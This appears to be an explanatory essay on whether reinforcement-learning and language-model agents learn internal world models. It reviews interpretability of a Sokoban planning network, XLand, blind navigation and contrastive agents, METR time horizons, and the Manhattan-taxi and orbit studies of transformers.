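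The probes had shown that the network stores routes, but not how it produces them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the weights produce these routes. The network's three layers each keep 32 numbers for every square, which makes 96 maps of the board, called channels. The researchers inspected all 96 and found that 59, which they called path channels, hold parts of routes. One kind, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will move right. The researchers could read the plan from the path channels without a probe.

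To check the channel labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels does not fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

To see how a route forms, suppose a row of squares has a box on square 2 and a target on square 6, so the player must push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. The network first activates the "box right" channel at square 2, because of the box, and at square 5, because of the target. One set of weights then spreads activity to the next square on the right, and another spreads it to the next square on the left. Squares 3 and 4 become active, joining the two parts of the route.

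Other weights allow the route to turn. If a box will move right from square 3, it will arrive at square 4, so activity in "box right" at square 3 can start activity in "box down" at square 4. These weights are weaker than the ones for going straight, so routes tend to turn only when they can't go straight.

Walls produce negative activity. If a wall blocks the row at square 5, the weights that spread activity backwards also spread this negative activity to squares 4 and 3, which cancels the last part of the route and lets an alternative develop. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

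When two routes start from the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other at that square until only the stronger one is left. In a level with two equally good routes, one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights connecting these channels, both routes stayed active. They also found the spreading weights and this competition in four other separately trained networks. To test their account further, they made the spreading weights 1.4 times as strong, which allowed the network to solve a 40 by 40 level although it had only trained on 10 by 10 boards.

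These findings also bear on whether the network searches, meaning that it generates several plans, predicts how well each would turn out and chooses the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it does not, partly because they could not find any estimate of a plan's value. The circuit described in 2025 does hold competing routes and select one, but it uses a cruder method than comparing their expected rewards. Every step reduces the reward, so under such a comparison longer routes would have weaker activity, but they don't. The circuit tends to select short routes because they connect the box to the target first.

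Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless compare the activity to a value function. The comparison is reasonable for telling possible routes from blocked ones, but less so for ranking possible routes by reward. Taufeeque and colleagues also present the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The network plans by Bush and colleagues' definition, because it predicts that some routes will fail, drops them and acts on the ones that remain.

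### Whether the network has a transition function

A plan specifies what the agent will do and where the boxes will go as a result. Unlike a transition function, it does not specify what would happen if the agent did something else.

The weights that extend the routes come closer to a world model. They encode the rule that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, and the negative activity encodes that it can't enter a wall. Because the network applies the same weights everywhere, the rule holds for any square on any board. Taufeeque and colleagues cautiously say they found "some components of a transition model".

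A complete transition function would give the next board for any board and any move, including moves the agent would never make. It would have to include the rules that the player must stand behind a box to push it and that one box can block another. The network seems to take some account of these rules, because it dropped planned routes when the player couldn't get behind the box. But a few changed plans don't show that it would predict the right board for every move.

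Bush and colleagues conclude that the network has an "implicit" model of its environment, because its representations are enough to plan future actions and predict their relevant consequences. This fairly describes how the network uses the information. By the stricter definition of a world model, the network has part of an internal one. This part guides the agent's decisions, unlike a model that an outsider merely recovers from an agent's choices.

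The experiments with added walls don't settle this question, because a wall is visible in the current state and adding one doesn't change the rules. In the picture experiment with people, the researchers changed the transitions themselves. An equivalent test in Sokoban would make boxes slide two squares when pushed. The network would presumably keep extending its routes one square at a time until further training changed its weights, whereas an agent that kept an explicit count of transitions could correct its model after a few pushes.

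The case for planning is still much stronger for the Sokoban agent than for Wang and colleagues' network. Two prepared responses were enough for the two-step task as they set it up, but no short list of responses could cover the Sokoban levels. Researchers have also changed the Sokoban agent's stored plans and found that its behaviour changed to match.

### What the design supplied

The design of the network made this kind of planning much easier to learn. A push in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares, and the same rules apply everywhere on the board. The network likewise has a place in its memory for each square, and it combines information from neighbouring squares using the same weights everywhere. It can build a long route from a rule about single squares by repeating its layers. An LSTM without this spatial layout solved only 74 per cent of ordinary levels.

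However, the network had to learn the rules of the game and what each channel should represent through training on reward, because its layout specified neither. Bush and colleagues tested it after every million moves for the first 50 million and found that the probes' scores rose during the same period in which the agent began to benefit from extra time. This suggests a connection, although many of a network's abilities improve together early in training. The value iteration network's 56 per cent shows that a design closer to a planning algorithm did not guarantee success.

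Planning may not require recurrence. Bush and colleagues report evidence of plans in a ResNet, which has no memory from one move to the next, as do Taufeeque and colleagues. But a ResNet also processes the board as a grid, so this doesn't show that an agent could learn to plan without a suitable spatial layout. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, another game on a grid. They leave open whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan in any kind of environment.

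The agent's goals are also narrow. Its task is always to cover every target with a box. The board shows where the targets are, and their positions vary between levels, with more than 600,000 possible combinations for four targets on the 64 squares inside the outer wall. But nobody can ask the agent to leave a box in a corner or to fill the targets in a particular order. Training for this one kind of goal taught the network predictions that help achieve it, but did not reward it for learning the consequences of moves that never help.

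## Agents trained without a model on many tasks

The Sokoban player always has the same kind of goal, but researchers have also used model-free training for agents that take a goal as an input. Some of these agents accept a pair of coordinates, and others accept a huge variety of arrangements of objects and players.

### The XLand games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a vast collection of computer-generated games that DeepMind used to train agents. Each game takes place in a simulated 3D landscape of floors and ramps, with up to three players and objects of four shapes and three colours. A player sees the scene from its own position and can move, carry objects and use a gadget that either freezes an object in place or briefly removes an object or another player. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal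 speed.

Goals combine simple conditions, such as one thing being near another, on it, holding it or seeing it. For example, a goal may require a player either to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or to keep an opponent in view. The player receives its goal as an input and earns one point for every step on which the goal is satisfied. A goal can have up to three alternatives of three conditions each, drawn from about 200 possible conditions, so there are more than 10^18 different goals.

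These goals, however, all have a depth of 1 by the measure used in the 2025 theorem, which gives no bound at that depth. Each goal is a situation that the agent should bring about and maintain, and none requires it to achieve one thing and then another. An agent with unlimited time, in a world where it could undo every mistake, could achieve any possible goal of this kind by trial and error. XLand's time limit requires more than trial and error, because an agent with two alternatives scores higher if it can tell which it will achieve sooner.

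Stooke and colleagues trained a recurrent network with V-MPO, a model-free algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. One part of the network is a value function that estimates the reward to expect from pursuing each alternative in the goal. Another part estimates which of the goal's conditions are currently true. Neither is a transition function, because neither predicts the next state.

Many of the possible games are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. The training system therefore tested each new game with the agent and with a player that moved at random. It kept the game only if the random player did badly and the agent reliably did better, but not so well that it had nothing left to learn. Training ran for five generations, each learning partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, the agents earned reward for achieving a goal and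 then for undoing it, which encouraged them to explore. An agent starting from scratch learned nothing useful without the selection of games and this reward. When training included both, the agent needed 16 billion steps, about 68 years of play at normal speed, to earn some reward in 84 per cent of the test games.

### Scores on new games

The researchers tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks held out of its training. It earned some reward in 95 per cent of them, and they judged the rest impossible even for a person. They also compared its score with the best that a fixed set of earlier agents could achieve. It reached at least 82 per cent of that reference score in nine games out of ten, and its median score was 112 per cent of the reference.

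Stooke and colleagues avoided reporting a single average because it could hide complete failures on a small share of the tasks. But their measure is still much weaker than the theorem's failure rate δ. An agent gets credit for taking part in a game if it earns one point out of a possible 900, and the reference score isn't the best possible score, as the median of 112 per cent shows. The agent's results on the 42 hand-designed games give a better idea of its absolute performance. It averaged 585 points on these, at least 65 per cent of the best possible average.

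When the researchers replaced the agent's goal partway through a game, it scored almost exactly as well as an agent that had just started with the new goal. It therefore adjusts when the value of an outcome changes, as the devaluation test requires. A model isn't needed to explain this, since the agent had trained on about 700,000 games and could switch from one learned response to another.

These scores date from 2021, and much of the research on general agents has since moved to language models and learned simulators. DeepMind later developed Genie, which generates interactive environments and is listed by Zidan and colleagues among recent world simulators. Such a simulator is a world model, but an agent without an explicit model could still train inside it.

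### Where the XLand agent failed

In one hand-designed game, a chasm separated the agent from the object it had to reach. The agent fell in and could not get out. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it behaved as if it could never get trapped, because no training world contained a place without an exit. The 2025 theorem also assumes an environment where the agent can't get trapped. A planner might have done better. Players in XLand often meet ledges that they can't climb without a ramp, and a planner that applied this to the walls of the chasm could have worked out that it would be stuck.

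The agent sometimes built a ramp to reach a higher floor, but it failed when it had to build several ramps to climb several floors. Of the failures described, this one is the closest to failing at a goal of greater depth, because each ramp is a sub-goal the agent must achieve before the next.

In another game, the agent had to lure a player who was following it onto a particular floor. It could not see the other player's goal and did not experiment to discover how that player behaved, as it needed to. It needed another 100 million steps of training, about half an hour of computing, to succeed consistently on an easy version of this game, just as the Q-learning robot needs new experience when its charger has moved.

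### Trial and error

The agent experimented with objects. In one game it had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. It began by pushing all three together, looked at the result, and rearranged them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds it happened on a correct arrangement, inspected it and stopped. In a game without ramps, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been only a habit of moving things around when the agent had no better response.

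This resembles Brooks's idea of using the world as its own model. If the agent can move a cube and look at where it ends up, it doesn't need to foresee the result. But it does need to recognise success from the image, because it never receives its reward as an input. The researchers found that its activations contained information about whether the goal was currently satisfied, about time, and about objects it was holding. They report no test of whether the activations also contained the result of a particular action.

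The method is slow and works only when the agent can undo its mistakes. The agent can shuffle cubes without harm, but the game ends if it tests a chasm by stepping into it. Its successes and failures therefore match Kirsh's distinction between tasks with and without irreversible effects.

### Finding the way without seeing

An XLand agent can often look at its surroundings again instead of remembering them. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained an agent that can't see. They placed it in digital copies of real houses and gave it the coordinates of a destination and its own position and heading. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. They trained it with a policy-gradient algorithm for about 2 billion steps, rewarding it for getting closer to the destination and stopping there. Its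 network was an ordinary LSTM, without the board-like memory that helped the Sokoban player.

The agent reached its destination 95.1 per cent of the time in houses it had never visited. The researchers also measured path efficiency, which compares the length of the shortest path with that of the agent's path and counts a failure as zero.

| Agent | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
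| Agent with a depth camera, trained on more houses | 94.0% | 83.0% |
| Fixed rule: head for the goal and follow any wall, always told the better way to turn | 100% | 46.0% |

The blind agent mostly followed walls too. It detected a wall by trying to move forward and finding that its position had not changed as expected, and a simple probe of its activations was 98 per cent accurate at detecting whether it had just hit something. An agent without memory almost never succeeded, and performance improved as the memory covered more steps, up to about a thousand.

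To find out what this memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it into a second blind agent, which then had to make the same trip. The second agent had the same design and had learned to use inherited memories. Its path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first agent. Not all of the difference came from the memory, since second agents that started with an empty memory still scored about 72 per cent. An untrained network's memory of the same route was no better than an empty one.

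The second agent skipped detours that the first had made while looking for a way around obstacles, and it sometimes cut across space that the first had never entered. It did equally well travelling back from the destination to the start. These results are consistent with a map but not with a stored list of moves.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the real floor plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5 per cent with the trained agent's memory and 12.5 per cent with an untrained network's. The decoded plans were therefore rough, and some of their detail came from what the decoder had learned about houses in general. For example, when the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall to make a corridor.

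### Maps and transition functions

A map of free space records where the walls are but not what each action does, so it is not a transition function. In a house where nothing moves, however, predicting a forward move requires only the map and the rule that the agent advances 25 centimetres unless something blocks it.

One experiment suggests that agents of this kind can learn such a rule. Wijmans and colleagues trained a version of the second agent that received no position or heading readings. It had to keep track of its location using the inherited memory and its previous actions, which requires at least a rough estimate of what each action does. It often completed trips of up to 5 metres. However, this version needed special training, with an extra reward for turning the right way, so the original agent may not have learned the rule in the same form.

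The evidence for an internal world model is therefore good for the layout of the house and weaker for the effects of actions. The agent's memory also omits a great deal. Decoders located the agent's earlier positions less accurately when they were on a detour. The agent needed to remember how to reach its destination, and its training did not reward a complete map.

Results were mixed for agents that could see. Wijmans and colleagues decoded maps from the memory of a trained agent with a depth camera. These maps scored slightly lower than those decoded from an untrained network, 40.1 compared with 42.9 per cent, although the trained agent did better on another measure. An agent with a camera can look for the doorway when it gets there, so it may not need a detailed map. Good sensors can replace stored information about the present state, as they did in Brooks's robots.

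### When a value is also a prediction

Unlike the XLand and blind agents, a contrastive reinforcement learning agent is trained to predict future states. It learns its values from these predictions but has no transition function to plan with. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that the scores the agent learns correspond exactly to a goal-conditioned value function.

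The agent explores and records its trajectories. A network called the critic then receives a state s and an action a, together with several candidate states. One candidate, g, came later in the same trajectory, and the rest come from other trajectories. The critic gives each candidate a score f, and training reduces the loss

−log [ e^f(s,a,g) / Σ e^f(s,a,g') ],

where the sum runs over all the candidates g'. With four candidates and equal scores, the loss is 1.39. If the true later state scores 3 points more than the others, the loss falls to 0.14.

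To achieve a low loss, the critic must learn how much more often g follows this state and action than it appears in the agent's experience overall. The logarithm of that ratio is an ideal score. Suppose the slippery-corridor robot always drives right after its first action, and stays in room 3 once there. The critic's training examples use a discount factor of 0.9, so each further step into the future is 10 per cent less likely to supply the later state. From room 2, the later state is room 3 with probability 0.976 if the robot first goes right and 0.792 if it first goes left. If room 3 makes up 60 per cent of all candidates, the ideal scores are log(0.976/0.6) = 0.49 for right and log(0.792/0.6) = 0.28 for left, so a robot with room 3 as its goal goes right.

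The probability of 0.976 is also one tenth of 9.76, the value of room 2 in the original corridor task, where reaching room 3 earned 10 points. The score for whether an action will lead to a given state is therefore both a value and a prediction. With a discount factor of 0, the predicted probabilities would be the transition function.

This makes the label "model-free" hard to apply. The critic is a separate part of the agent trained to predict outcomes, and the policy learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly. The critic falls short of an explicit world model because it predicts where the agent will be over a long period under its present policy, not what will happen at the next step. If someone blocked a corridor, the agent would have to learn new scores, much like the learner with stored predictions in the picture experiment.

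### Very deep networks

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used this method to train simulated robots to reach given goals without demonstrations or a designed reward. Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers. Increasing the depth from 4 to as many as 64 layers multiplied the time the robots spent near their goals by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks, by more than 20 in long mazes and by more than 50 on some humanoid tasks. A humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked. With 256 layers, a humanoid learned to vault over a wall.

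The deep contrastive agents beat all the other goal-conditioned methods on 8 of 10 tasks. Those methods included versions of actor-critic algorithms that learn Q-values by the usual error-correcting rule, and these versions gained nothing from more than four layers. The Wang and Bortkiewicz group concludes that the contrastive objective is critical to the improvement. If so, the agent's performance depends heavily on prediction, even though it doesn't plan.

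In one maze, the agent had to first move away from its goal to get around a wall. A 4-layer critic gave high scores to positions close to the goal in a straight line, even those on the wrong side of the wall. A 64-layer critic's scores followed the path through the maze, so it had learned more about which places led to which.

The researchers also tested whether an agent could combine short trips into longer ones. They trained it only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on goals up to about 6 units away. The 4-layer network reached only the easiest of these, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the hardest. A planner with an accurate model of single steps could join them into a route of any length, but this agent only sometimes succeeded on trips longer than those in its training.

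Deep networks also needed good experience to learn from. A deep network that learned from experience collected by a shallow one did as badly as a shallow network. There was also little evidence that depth helped agents that learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of exploring.

### Comparisons with an agent that has a model

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) presented another borderline case, MR.Q, in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. MR.Q learns a value function from features that it trains by predicting dynamics, as a model-based agent does. These predictions give it something to learn from even when rewards are rare. Its designers call it model-free because it never uses the predictions to plan or to generate simulated experience.

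DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), is a model-based agent. It compresses its observations into an internal state and learns to predict the next internal state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV3's policy and value function learn purely from sequences generated by this model. DreamerV3 is therefore closer to Dyna than to a robot that plans each move.

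| Agent | What its designers train it to predict | How it uses the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| XLand agent | Future reward, and which conditions hold now | To improve its policy and compare alternatives in its goal |
| Blind agent | Future reward | To improve its policy |
| Contrastive agent | Which states will follow an action | To score actions for a given goal |
| MR.Q | Dynamics | To learn features for its value function |
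| DreamerV3 | Next internal state, reward and whether the episode continues | To generate experience for training its policy |

Neither approach clearly scores higher. DreamerV3 handles more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, which requires first making a series of tools, but DreamerV3 succeeds at this only occasionally, according to *TransDreamerV3* (2025). Fujimoto and colleagues report that MR.Q, which also uses the same settings throughout, is competitive with both specialised and general methods on several common benchmarks.

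The usual advantage of a model is that the agent needs less experience. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as competitive on Atari100K, a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of play per game. But the model-free Sokoban player learned much faster than I2A, which had a learned model. MR.Q has fewer parameters than general-purpose model-based agents, and it trains and runs substantially faster.

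These comparisons help an engineer choose a method, but they provide little evidence about whether a general agent needs a world model. DreamerV3 and MR.Q are general algorithms in that the same settings work when an engineer trains an agent for a new task. The theorem is about a single trained agent that can accept many goals. The DreamerV3 paper names a single world model for many domains as a direction for future research. In the theorem's sense, the XLand agent is more general than an agent trained for one Atari game, even if the Atari agent's algorithm works on more benchmarks.

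A win for MR.Q would not show that an agent can do without predicting the dynamics, because MR.Q learns to predict them during training. Even a win for plain Q-learning would not settle whether the tasks require knowledge of the dynamics. If they did, model-free and model-based agents would both have to acquire it and could score similarly, but they could also score similarly if the tasks didn't require it.

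A better test would take one agent that was not trained to predict future states, give it a wide range of goals with several steps, and try to recover the transition probabilities from its choices. The XLand agent comes closest in the range of its goals, but none of those goals specified a sequence of steps. Stooke and colleagues also examined the agent's activations and behaviour but did not try to recover transition probabilities.

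## Language-model agents and competence with a faulty map

The most capable general agents of 2026 are language models, which accept almost any goal a person can write down. For example, "Find the bug, fix it, then update the manual" is a sequence of three sub-goals, which no XLand goal could express. But these agents can't be evidence of what an agent learns without training in prediction, because engineers train them to predict text before training them to act.

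### Two stages of training

In the first stage, called pretraining, a network reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This stage uses no reward. The network mostly learns what people tend to write, but some text also records actions and their results. Suppose a transcript shows a programmer deleting a folder and then listing the folders that remain. To predict the list, the network has to take the deletion into account, so it is learning what an action does.

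The second stage is reinforcement learning, usually with a policy-gradient method. For example, the agent makes four attempts to repair a program, and only one passes the automatic tests. That attempt earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the average is 0.25. The algorithm makes the tokens of the successful attempt more probable, because it scored 0.75 above the average, and those of the other three less probable, because they scored 0.25 below it. Engineers usually exclude the output of the tests and other tools from this update, because the agent didn't choose it. The second stage therefore doesn't directly train the network to predict the effects of its actions.

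A language model is a mixed case. "Model-free" accurately describes only the second stage of its training, but it doesn't have a separate, explicit world model to consult either, since the same weights produce both its predictions and its actions.

An agent also needs software around the network. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. It builds the prompts, calls the tools and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. Because the harness returns each result to the network as text, the agent can adapt during a task while its weights stay fixed, as Wang and colleagues' network did on the two-step task.

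### How long a task they can complete

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation research organisation METR, provides a widely used measure of these agents. METR records how long human experts need for over a hundred software tasks. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

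METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this figure is a lower bound. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models when it introduced a new set of tasks in January, but most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error.

A long horizon doesn't imply a low failure rate δ in the theorem's sense, because δ depends on the goal the agent performs worst on. The horizon also can't be converted into a goal depth, because METR measures hours of human work, not the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. Mistakes are also easier to recover from in software, since an agent can often run its program, read the error message and try again.

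Researchers can more easily check what a network has learned about the world behind its training data when they know all the rules of that world.

### A map of Manhattan from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. The city's records contain only the start and end of each trip, so the researchers computed the routes themselves on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions.

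The first training set had 2.9 million shortest routes. The second had 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, which imitated traffic. The third had 91 million random walks. The transformers learned only to predict the next direction, but each worked as a goal-conditioned policy because it received a destination and chose the turns.

For new pairs of start and destination, 96 to 99 per cent of the routes were valid. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, and a probe of their activations identified the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time.

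Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. They imagine a version of Connect Four in which players fill a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random has no model of the board, but its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

The researchers based stricter tests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which concerns automata, systems with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. By this theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. For example, if two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, any onward route that is legal for one is legal for the other. The researchers sampled 30 onward routes from the transformer after one history, and the transformer failed if it rejected any turn in those routes after the other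 history.

Another test used pairs of states in which some sequence of turns is legal from one state but not the other. Recall is the share of these distinguishing sequences that the transformer recognised. Precision is the share of the transformer's own distinctions that were correct.

| Training routes | Treats equal states alike | Distinguishes states: precision | Distinguishes states: recall |
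|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The test of equal states is very strict. If each onward route had 40 turns and the errors were evenly spread, a model that rejected about one turn in 1,700 would fail half the time. The low scores on the test of telling different states apart are harder to excuse. The two transformers trained on efficient routes missed most of the differences.

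The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each transformer's routes. They sampled 6,400 random pairs of start and destination and traced the directions, adding a new street only when a turn didn't exist on the real map. The random-walk transformer's map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need bridges to cross others. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the transformer's map.

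These random trips, whose start and end points followed a different pattern from the training data, were also harder for the transformers. The share of valid routes fell to between 65 and 80 per cent.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then made the transformers take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the chosen turn with a random legal one that kept the destination within reach. The table shows how often the route was still valid.

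| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The training set of shortest routes averages about 38 turns per route. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about 32 per cent of such routes would include at least one, and 31 per cent of the test routes failed. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make most of the affected routes fail.

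MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* reports that all the navigation models failed when detours were added, and quotes Vafa as saying that the test closed 1 per cent of the streets. The published test instead changed individual turns, and the random-walk transformer performed well until most of its turns were random. It was trained on every kind of turn, whereas the others were trained only on efficient ones.

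Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, a board game. They compared a transformer trained on championship games with one trained on artificially generated games. When they replaced 10 per cent of the moves with other legal moves, the championship-trained model produced a valid game 5 per cent of the time and the other model 97 per cent. Championship players avoid bad positions, so their games contain little information about what happens in those positions.

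### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts accurately has also learned the mechanism behind its data. They contrast Kepler, who could predict where a planet would be, with Newton, whose laws also explained its motion and applied to other problems.

The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer to predict the positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. They then trained the transformer further to predict the force on a planet. Given the correct forces at 1 per cent of the positions in our own solar system, it predicted the others poorly.

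In a larger test, a program searched for the formula that best matched the transformer's predicted forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). It found Newton's law every time when it was given predictions from a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities.

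Nobody could work out the mass of a planet much lighter than its sun from its positions, because it follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. This could make the test seem unfair, but the researchers had included two correct forces from each test system in the training data, which helps with any quantity that stays constant along an orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the search again produced a wrong law.

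It is still unclear why the transformer failed, and this is the central question of *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). The network's design may be part of the reason. Vafa and colleagues note that in 2023 other researchers recovered the law of gravity from a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

The transformer in the orbit experiment predicted the next positions almost perfectly, and the simulation involves no actions, so the experiment doesn't show that the transformer lacked a transition function. Vafa and colleagues use "world model" to mean the underlying state, here the masses, relative positions and velocities, and they test whether the network relies on that state when learning something new. A network can fail this test even if it predicts well within its training conditions.

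Their Othello results suggest that such networks instead learn the information their original task requires. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the real one.

### Whether the experiments contradict the theorem

The taxi experiment is compatible with the 2025 theorem because each destination is a goal of depth 1, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. In Manhattan, every turn leads to one place, so all the transition probabilities are 0 or 1 and the theorem's bound on the error is zero. One could therefore recover the map exactly from an agent with a δ below 1 on every goal with several steps.

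A detour resembles a goal with several steps, such as "turn north here, and then reach the museum", because the agent has to continue from a street that it might not have chosen. The transformers trained on efficient routes usually failed on detours, so their success with ordinary trips was too narrow for the theorem to apply. The transformer that handled the widest range of situations also did best on the tests of its map. This suggests that the theorem describes something that matters in practice, although an experiment can't confirm a mathematical proof.

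The random-walk transformer is the hardest case for this reading, because it coped with detours even though its reconstructed map contained impossible streets. However, about 20 per cent of its routes were invalid when the researchers chose starts and destinations at random, so it wasn't reliable over all trips either. Guarantees for single transitions may suit such an agent better than a guarantee that requires competence at every goal.

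### Whether agents use predictions

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether agents benefit from an explicit world model supplied to them. Nine language models that also accept images attempted four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. At each turn, the agent could either act or first try an action in a simulator. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

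| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks on which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

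Only the two GPT-5 models improved. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 684 tasks per model, and at that sample size, differences of up to about 5 percentage points could be due to chance. The results are therefore better evidence that the simulator didn't help than that it hurt performance. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, performance fell further.

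Some of that loss may come from the set-up. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action uses up a turn just as a real one does, so frequent simulation leaves an agent with fewer turns for acting. The agents also used the simulator badly, getting stuck in repeated actions or revising their plans without making progress. Agents that called it more often succeeded less often, though difficult tasks may have led them to call it more.

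The researchers also gave the models questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Average accuracy changed by at most 1 percentage point. GPT-5 never used the generator, and apart from the two Llama models, none used it on more than 10 per cent of the questions.

An agent may have good reason to ignore a simulator if it can already predict the result itself. That is unlikely to explain the Sokoban results, where no language model solved more than 14 per cent of the levels, with or without the simulator. The small model-free network described earlier solved 99 per cent of a different set of levels by planning internally. An accurate world model is thus of little use to an agent that hasn't learned when to consult it or how to use its predictions.

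These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Qian and colleagues did not train them to use the simulator. The researchers left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. They recommend reinforcement learning that rewards useful simulations, which might change the result. They also mention recent work in which language models for code predict what a program will do before answering. Agents may therefore learn internal prediction more easily in programming, where the rules are exact and training text contains many examples of commands and their output.

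### LeCun, Sutton and the case for text prediction

Alliancy reported in September 2026 that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In a 2022 paper, he proposed an agent that plans with an explicit world model, which predicts the results of possible actions in a compressed form.

The best objection to LeCun is that language models could learn to make predictions without being designed to, as the Sokoban network did. They already complete software tasks that take experts many hours. LeCun's case is stronger for physical tasks, because people rarely write down what happens when they pick up a cup. Qian and colleagues' agents did not benefit from a simulator, but this is only weak evidence against him, because those agents could choose whether to use it, while LeCun's design would require the agent to plan with its model.

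Richard Sutton, who introduced Dyna, made a different criticism in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He added that they have no goal, and therefore no standard for whether an action was right. Sutton wants agents to learn from the results of their own actions, and to learn a model of the world in the same way.

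Sutton's criticism fits pretraining better than the complete agent, because the second stage supplies a goal and rewards actions by their results. Even in pretraining, a network that predicts the output of a command is predicting what will happen. The criticism applies more strongly after training, when the weights of most such agents stay fixed. A surprising result can then change what the agent does for the rest of the task, but it doesn't improve the network's predictions in the next task.

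Patel replied in an essay the following month, arguing that language models do develop a rich representation of the world because their training encourages it, and that the definition of a world model should not depend on the process that produces it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had similarly argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality behind the text.

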